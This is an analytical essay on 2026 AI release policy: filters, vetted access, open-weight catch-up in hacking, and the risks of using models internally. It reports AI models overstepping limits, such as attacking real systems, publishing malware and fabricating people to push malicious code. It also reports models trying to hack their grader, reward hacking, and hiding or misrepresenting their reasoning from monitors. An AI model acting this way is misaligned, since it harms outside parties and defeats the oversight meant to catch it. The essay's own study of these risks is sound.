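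More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. Davies found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how hard safeguards were to break across many systems. Developers improved safeguards through effort and investment. Anthropic, for example, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5.

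Encouragingly, this means developers can improve robustness if they invest in it. It also means that a company under pressure to release quickly can offer a very capable model with poor protection. The results so far come from filters that recognise dangerous subjects, and such filters would not stop a model from deceiving its users.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. That goal is reasonable for cyberattacks, which criminals usually want to repeat against many targets, but it offers weaker protection when a single success could be catastrophic.

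### The legitimate work that filters block

A developer can miss fewer attacks by blocking more requests, but this mostly affects harmless users. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filters trigger in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5. Out of 10,000 sessions, the filters interrupt 500, and at least 499 of those are harmless.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite filters meant to stop it from looking for them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

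In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). So in the model's first two months, its safeguards had blocked many biology requests that Anthropic later judged safe enough to allow. Virology and toxicology remained blocked. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began letting all users look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program. It still blocks searching for flaws in finished programs without the source code, which attackers do more often.

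In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, Mowshowitz defended the broad filters. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the stronger model to everyone without them, so the choice was between losing Fable for 5% of requests and losing it for all of them.

That argument is good for the average user but much less persuasive for people whose whole job falls within a blocked subject. Anthropic warns that users should expect frequent hand-offs even in routine cybersecurity work, and it does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. The public release changes little for these specialists, whose access to the model's full abilities depends on vetting.

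### Who does the vetting, and whom does it shut out?

Companies run the vetted programmes and choose who gets in, sometimes under government direction. Anthropic takes applications through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. It planned the expansion of Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. After the suspension in June, it restored access for a group of American organisations only once the government approved.

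The developer has to verify users' identities before the conversation begins, because the model can't reliably tell who is using it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The model may therefore do little to stop a thief who logs in to an approved account and claims to be testing the company's defences.

Contracts, monitoring and the threat of losing access discourage leaks, but they become less reliable as a programme grows. Suppose 200 organisations each give 20 people access, and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of leaking their access or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one breach in a year is about 33%, rising to about 98% with 2,000 organisations. These numbers are illustrative, but small leaks have already happened. For example, an unapproved group gained access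 to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

A breach of this kind is less serious than leaked weights because the provider can close the account, but only if it notices the breach. Anthropic normally requires customers using Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days, but some cybersecurity customers whose contracts already ruled out storage can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. The exemption lasts until Anthropic can offer a system that monitors data held on the customer's own computers, so for now investigators have the least evidence about some of the users with the fewest restrictions.

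Vetting users does not protect against unauthorised actions by the model itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI tested AI agents with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. AISI noted that the setup did not reflect commercial use, but vetted access to Mythos also relaxes cyber safeguards.

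Vetting works best for applicants backed by an institution, who can prove who they are and why they need access. A bank's security team can do that easily, but a self-taught researcher who finds flaws for a living may be just as honest and have much less proof to offer. Anthropic's biology programme was to begin with a small number of researchers, while most of their colleagues used a weaker model. Even trusted testers are not guaranteed early access, since AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release.

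### Do filters only hide the danger?

Sceptics object that filters block dangerous abilities without removing them. If Fable's filters fail, it can do whatever Mythos can, and each upgrade gives the filters more to block. Someone who stole the weights would not have to get past the filters. The AI Frontiers commentary on open models also objected to relying mainly on the developer's control.

The usual reply is that a provider can repair a hosted service or switch it off. Anthropic did both in the Amazon case, suspending Fable 5 on the day of the government's order and restoring it 19 days later with the new filter. AI Frontiers itself accepted that keeping a model closed measurably lowers risk, because the developer can watch for misuse and suspend users.

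However, when a company switches off a model, its customers lose access and it loses revenue. Anthropic cut off every customer because of a technique that, by its own account, exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. Every other model it tested could produce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic acted because a government ordered it to, and a company that depends on the revenue might wait longer if the choice were its own.

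Repairs also come too late for some kinds of harm. If a criminal is using a model to attack one company after another, a fix protects the companies not yet attacked, but it can't take back instructions the model has already given for making a weapon. AISI's red team got one commercial system to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home, and a malicious user who had received the same instructions would still have them after a patch.

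So the reply is stronger for hacking than for biology. The reply also depends on the provider learning about a failure before too many people exploit it. Anthropic pays researchers to report jailbreaks and has set up a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock, but attackers have an incentive to keep effective techniques secret.

### Selling the results instead of the model

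A company can also let people benefit from a model without letting them instruct it. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic offers it to all Claude Enterprise customers, including those it has not vetted to use Mythos directly. These customers get much of the defensive value of the model's hacking skills, but they cannot directly ask it to write an exploit.

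A fixed product is easier to protect than a general chatbot because the developer decides which tasks it performs and what kind of output it returns, and can reject anything else. Some risk remains because a list of flaws in code is also useful to an attacker, and a customer could submit code that belongs to someone else.

The developer can go further and use the model only inside the company. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos 5 to design proteins aimed at 14 biological targets and found strong drug candidates for nine of them. The company could sell or publish such results without giving anyone else access to the model's biology skills. Outsiders would still need to test the drugs, as they already do with drugs designed by people.

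Developers could make some models that are otherwise unreleasable useful to the public by offering only their products and results. This would not replace access to the model, because customers would get only the uses the developer had thought of and chosen to offer. A hospital with an unusual problem would have to persuade the company to work on it, and the company could favour the most profitable requests or compete with its own customers. The approach also works poorly for a model that might act against its developer's intentions, since it could hide a new flaw in code it was asked to repair. Human reviewers would catch the flaw only if they understood the code well enough.

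## Does withholding a model work when others are catching up?

Filters and vetting control the use of one company's model, but not of other companies' models with the same skills. Once someone releases the weights of an equally capable model, people who were refused the original can use that instead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking, 16 days later. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that built exploits at about the same rate. Anthropic's restriction therefore kept this skill from the general public for less than five months, and its value depends on what defenders could do in that time.

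### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to measure the lag is to look for the first closed model that scored as well as a given open one. If an open model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, then

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to an index of general ability. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, scored 51 in June, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The lag is thus the age of the open model's closest equal, and a short lag can go with a large difference in ability.

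The most detailed estimate of the lag in hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and several simulated networks to break into from start to finish. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for other skills.

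| Skill | Open models tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Open models as a group | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

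The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the skill available to everyone had risen.

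Estimates differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than overall, where it matched one from December 2025. Differences of two or three months between estimates probably reflect the choice of tests as much as the models.

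Benchmarks can also make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, and models can cheat. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating in an outside evaluation. The formula also ignores closed models that nobody outside the company has seen, which Tech Jack Solutions noted could make the true lag longer than Epoch AI's four months.

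However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An attacker who downloads one can spend as long as they like improving it.

A developer withholding a model has to judge how long others will take to match it, and none of these figures measures that directly. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had put that model about seven months ahead of the trend, so a simple extrapolation would have given defenders about a year, but they got much less time than that.

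### When did open models match Mythos Preview?

The first claims that other models were catching up came almost at once. The security company Aisle took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap open models. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* reports that all eight models spotted the main flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

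This comparison did not test the search for flaws, because Aisle had already chosen the code that contained them, whereas Mythos Preview had found them in whole programs. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code and one serious flaw, and a model recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless pieces. Its user then has about 500 reports to check, of which one is real. Cloudflare, which tried Mythos Preview on its own code, said this is a common problem with AI bug-finding, where speculative reports vastly outnumber solid ones and people have to dismiss them one by one. It found Mythos Preview clearly better, especially at combining several flaws into a working demonstration. Aisle's test also did not require the models to build an exploit, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

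Still, a company that already knows roughly where to look, or can build software to direct the search, may not need a frontier model. By June, Aisle was reporting that its own system beat Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could monitor how people used it.

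Open models have been slower to catch up. AISI placed GLM-5.2 no higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost never managed to turn Firefox flaws into exploits, although SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* made a stronger claim in June. In July, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% overall in the joint British and American assessment, while the best American models averaged 76.2%.

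GLM-5.3 is the first open model with a good claim to have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained it for this by having it practise on cybersecurity tasks, and held back the weights for two weeks from 14 August because of the risk. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their test, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance.

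Barry's wider index suggests more caution. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of about February, before Mythos Preview existed. The catch-up is probably best dated to late August for writing exploits and to November, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, for carrying out a long attack.

The open models also had weaker safeguards and were cheaper to use. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model that was much less capable.

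### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders used the head start to find and fix many flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing found more than 10,000. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

A delay helps in this way only if it is long enough for people to install the repairs as well as write them. A published fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).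 Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can be visible before users receive it. Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 could use that interval to build one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Companies install updates slowly for good reasons. They test updates first to make sure nothing crashes, and many updates require them to shut systems down. Most attacks therefore use flaws that already have a fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

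By that standard the head start was barely adequate. For flaws Anthropic reported on the day it announced Mythos Preview, the 135-day wait before publishing them ended on 20 August, about a week before Zhipu was due to release GLM-5.3's weights. Flaws Anthropic reported in June or July would still have been within the waiting period.

The delay also helps only if the defenders who need it can use it. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, called the lag a useful window but objected that early access had gone to companies that were already large. Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu made a similar complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Large companies' repairs protect their customers, but they don't help a hospital with old equipment and nobody to update it.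 SecureWorld quoted a warning that security cameras, door locks and building controls are especially exposed because their owners often don't know what they have installed and seldom update it.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach offers some support for Zhipu's argument. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos replied that this was overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

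Finally, a delay helps only if a defence exists, which is more often true of software than of biology. Suppose that every two months, half of the computers still vulnerable install a fix. After one month 29% are protected, and after five months 82%. If a vaccine against a new pathogen takes two years to develop, a five-month delay ends before anyone can be vaccinated. It might still give governments time to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, one of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues cited as a model for AI safeguards.

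Open models may be no further behind in biology than in hacking. AISI's estimates cover only hacking, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on one biology test, less than four months after o3's release. Temporary withholding is therefore a reasonable plan for hacking skills but a poor one for a model that could help design a pandemic. In that case the restriction would need to last until defences were ready, and the developer cannot make its competitors wait.

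Blanco reported that six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly tied to it and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks may mean that defenders used their head start well, or that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But criminals who run a model privately leave no records with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model they used. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considered private use the main danger because gangs could direct teams of AI hackers that no provider can observe or ban. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

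### Why one optimistic developer is enough

Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%.

When any one of several developers can release a model on its own, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no developer is reckless or greedy, and it gets worse as more developers reach the same capability.

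| Developers able to publish | If each errs 1% of the time | If each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |

Real developers do not judge independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If all five always agreed, the chance of a release would stay at 10%. The true figure is between 10% and 41%, and it rises if some developers are much less careful than the rest. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, what another considered too dangerous.

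GLM-5.3 is an example of such a disagreement. Both Zhipu and Anthropic recognised that their models had dangerous hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the weights after two weeks of testing with vetted partners, while Anthropic and OpenAI imposed lasting registration requirements. Zhipu may have been right that small defenders would gain more than criminals, but by publishing the weights it made the decision for everyone.

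Developers could reduce the curse by giving weight to each other's judgement. If a release needed approval from three of the five, the chance of a wrong one would fall from 41% to under 1%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it further, but a single mistaken objection could then block a safe model. If each developer also wrongly objected to 10% of safe models, the five would block 41% of safe releases. Any such rule would need an agreement that binds every developer.

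### Theft and copying

A rival does not have to build an equal model if it can steal the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues urged governments to treat protecting weights as a matter of national security, and counted insiders among the hardest threats to counter. If, for illustration, the chance of theft were 1% a month, the total chance would be about 5% over five months and 21% over two years. Because the risk accumulates, a restriction meant to last for years needs much better security than one meant to last a few months.

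A government that stole a model would probably keep it for its own use, so ordinary criminals would still lack the access that open release would give them. Defenders, however, might go on believing that they were ahead.

Distillation copies a model by training another model on its answers to large numbers of questions, so the copier needs only access to those answers. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign companies of distilling American models. It said the copies do not match the originals and only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", which is another reason the measured lag may be shorter than the real one. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thought the claim that copies fall short had recently stopped being reliably true, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample.

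Withholding a model makes distillation much harder because outsiders cannot query it, so a restriction may lengthen competitors' lag as well as make use of it. But it cannot stop a competitor from developing the same skills through its own training. Zhipu's cybersecurity exercises were one such route, and general progress in coding, which gave Mythos Preview its hacking ability, is another.

### Does restraint reward careless developers?

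If cautious companies hold back their best models, customers may go to less cautious ones, which then earn the money to build the next generation. CEPS wrote that restraint lasts only while nobody else builds the same product. There are signs of this in cybersecurity. Graphistry, a company that tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, told Axios it was the first open model it would recommend for work close to frontier quality. A defender whom Anthropic turns away can now download GLM-5.2 instead. In June, within about two weeks of the launch of Mythos 5, OpenAI made its own restricted hacking model more permissive, though the timing alone does not show that competition was the reason.

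The loss is smaller when a company can withhold one skill and sell the rest. Anthropic gave up some sales to security researchers, but programmers and office workers could still pay for Fable 5. If a model were dangerous in every use, its developer could not sell any of it. A company also risks little by waiting while its model is clearly ahead of the competition, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted about Anthropic in April.

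As rivals catch up, the drawbacks of withholding a model grow and the benefits shrink. In April, releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would have given criminals a skill they could not get elsewhere. By December, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were available for download, so refusing Mythos Preview to a legitimate researcher protected far fewer people. The case for restriction now applies to newer models such as Mythos 5.2, and a developer has to keep reviewing which skills are still scarce if its restrictions are to do some good.

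The objection also assumes that careless developers will stay careless. Zhipu's two-week delay, with early access for selected security partners, resembled what Anthropic had done for much longer in the spring. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen took it as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights better. Most organisations need more than two weeks to install a round of updates, but a company that accepts the principle of a delay can be pressed to make the next one longer.

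## Is such a model safe inside the company that built it?

A company that withholds a model usually keeps using it internally. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards than a customer would face. Keeping outsiders away therefore does little to prevent loss of control, and a misbehaving model inside the company may have access to the computers that train its successor.

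### What employees told Axios

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

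Her sources described two causes. First, companies train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, even bypassing safeguards if that raises their score. Second, companies monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before they act, but the sources said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors.

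Some saw a third option besides keeping frontier models internal or ending training, which was to sell outsiders narrower products in fields such as science and mathematics. If the sources are right about control, both internal use and selling narrower products leave a model that nobody can reliably control running inside the company. Ending training keeps the company from building a more dangerous model but doesn't address the risk from existing models.

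OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company is responsible for how it trains and uses its models as well as for releasing them. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed training one model to improve security. In the statements Mills quoted, neither company denied that its staff had these doubts.

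Two dozen sources, though many for a news report, are a small share of two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Readers cannot tell how many of the sources had worked with the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. Mills also gave no failure rate that anyone could check. Some researchers distrust such warnings from AI companies. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, dismissed the companies' talk of self-improving AI as a "hype train".

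Public evidence supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one internal model was well ahead of what the public could use. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people, and had reported that the reasoning of the Astra it did release was becoming harder to monitor. There is therefore good evidence that the strongest models are hard to control, but the claim that nobody can control them depends almost entirely on the anonymous sources.

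### Models that attacked real systems

The best-documented failures happened during the companies' own safety tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Among about 141,000 test runs, it found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

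All four cases came from exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. As usual in such tests, the models ran without cyber safeguards. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its later assessment was harsher. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw to see whether its actions changed. When the evidence more clearly showed that the systems were real, Mythos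 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise permitted the attack.

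Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that another of the four models was an internal research model that Anthropic had never intended for general release. The model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped after identifying the accounts as real. That may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. Withholding the model from the public had not protected the people whose accounts it entered. Vetting would not have helped either, since the people running the test were trusted and nobody had asked for an attack on a real organisation.

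Other tests suggest that the behaviour recurs. In the AI Security Institute's test with internet access, Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic recreated its own worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

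These cases are much stronger evidence of recklessness than of secret plans. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the attacks and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and that such behaviour is unlikely unless someone has told the model to hack something. But its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation as true. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests.

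In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried most about what a stronger model with similar faults could do. In the Hugging Face case, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group like that could take over computers across the whole internet. This was a personal forecast with no published calculation behind it, but the harm from a given fault does grow with the model's abilities, wherever the model runs.

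### What is different inside the company

None of the four Claude incidents began on Anthropic's own network, but the company still treats its models as a threat to it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had to guard against both thieves and its own models hacking their way out of its systems. It had cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In August it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

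A model that helps build its successor has opportunities that no customer can give it. Much of a modern model's training takes place in practice environments, which are automatically scored tasks. If a task is easy to cheat on, training rewards the model for cheating. Anthropic tested the effect of this by training a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

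The experiment shows how flawed training can damage a model even if nobody intends it. During a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged problems, including cheating and broken tasks, in more than 10% of the environments it was using for real training. If an untrustworthy model writes or checks those environments, it could pass its faults on to the next model, by accident or on purpose. People would then have to find those faults in a successor better at hiding them.

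Internal use has safety advantages. The company can log everything, read the logs without worrying about customers' privacy, and stop the model without cutting off customers. But the company has to use these advantages, and before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

### Should the public get the model first?

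In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2 December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed requiring companies to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to develop a successor.

The argument has three steps:

1. Building a more capable successor is the most dangerous use of a model.
2. The problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with that work.
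3. So a model that is too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor.

Patel illustrated the second step with monitoring. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a user make a biological weapon, they cannot be relied on to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. Patel wanted companies to release models only with safeguards, which they could take time to build first. The public version could even refuse to do advanced AI research. Applied to 2026, the proposal would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research only if the public also had Fable, the same model with filters.

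The argument that such a model is also unsafe inside the company is largely right when the risk is loss of control. A company that cannot tell whether a model is deceiving it has no good reason to put that model in charge of training another. Restricting access to staff would leave the main danger in place and exclude many of the people who might notice it.

For misuse, the second step fails. A model that does exactly what its user wants and has no aims of its own would be dangerous on a public service, where some users want weapons, but much less so among a few hundred trusted researchers. In the earlier worked example, if the expected harm from each unblocked attempt is 7 units, the expected harm from misuse is 70 units on a public service and 0.7 inside the company. The company could reasonably keep such a model and refuse to share it.

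Resistance to manipulation still matters inside the company, because an internal agent may read a web page or file where an attacker has planted instructions. But the company can limit what its agents read, while a public service cannot control what millions of people type, so a model could be safe to use internally but unsafe to release. The reverse is also possible, if a model behaved well with customers and misbehaved only when it had access to its successor's training.

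Ninety days of public use could reveal rare faults that testing misses, provided ordinary use can trigger them and someone recognises them. A problem that appears once in a million sessions will probably never turn up in a thousand test runs, but a hundred million sessions would contain about a hundred examples.

The Mythos 5 case is a discouraging precedent. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, the public had used Fable 5 for about a month, not counting the suspension. Yet Anthropic learned of the problem by searching old test records after OpenAI's disclosure, not from its customers. It later found that Fable's cyber filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The filters that make public release acceptable can therefore also stop the public from seeing how the model behaves without them. Patel would allow a public version that refuses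 AI research, which would likewise stop the public from seeing how the model behaves in its most important use.

In a mostly favourable reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) also doubted that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. Ninety days without trouble would rule out some frequent and visible faults, but would be poor evidence of whether the model would behave differently with more freedom.

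### Could the rule cause the harm it warns of?

Patel's rule would give a company a much stronger reason to release a dangerous model, though it wouldn't force a release, since the company could leave the model unused or keep working on its safeguards. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build good public safeguards. It would have to wait 150 days in all before it could use the model for research. If it declared the safeguards ready after 10 days, it could start 50 days sooner. A company in a close race would be tempted to do that, and criminals would get a model that, without the rule, nobody would have pressed the company to release.

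An outside body could remove much of this temptation by deciding when the safeguards were good enough. The rule would also need a test of whether the public version was the same model as the internal one. Otherwise a company could meet the requirement by releasing a version so restricted that users learned almost nothing about the internal model working on its successor.

Release would also let competitors distill the model. Patel wanted to reduce races between companies, partly by preventing any one of them from building a secret lead. Sharing a model could prevent such a lead, but it could also speed up the companies that are behind.

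If a model is dangerous mainly because people could misuse it, a better rule would keep the outside scrutiny but not require public release. Independent testers could examine the unfiltered version under supervision and see the behaviour that public filters hide. Their tests would be less varied than public use and would do less to alert voters and governments, which was one of Patel's aims. If the company already considers a model safe enough to sell, Patel's rule has much smaller drawbacks, and its benefit is clearer because it stops the company from keeping the model secret merely to get ahead.

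### Would a waiting period help?

Patel was amending a proposal that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published two days earlier. Amodei wanted the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a significantly more capable model could help to improve future models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model speeds up the development of the next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the goal more firmly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

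Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January and postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

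The software developer Manton Reece thought even 14 days would help prevent a runaway loop. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) also noted that Amodei wants to limit how fast AI advances, whereas OpenAI's leaders want to limit how far it gets ahead of people.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a different delay that would cover almost all internal use. A company would file a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor and could then use those weights only for safety testing until the wait was over. Training could continue during the wait. If it had to stop, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

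| Proposal | Length of wait | When it starts | What the company must not do before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Use the model to make future models more capable |
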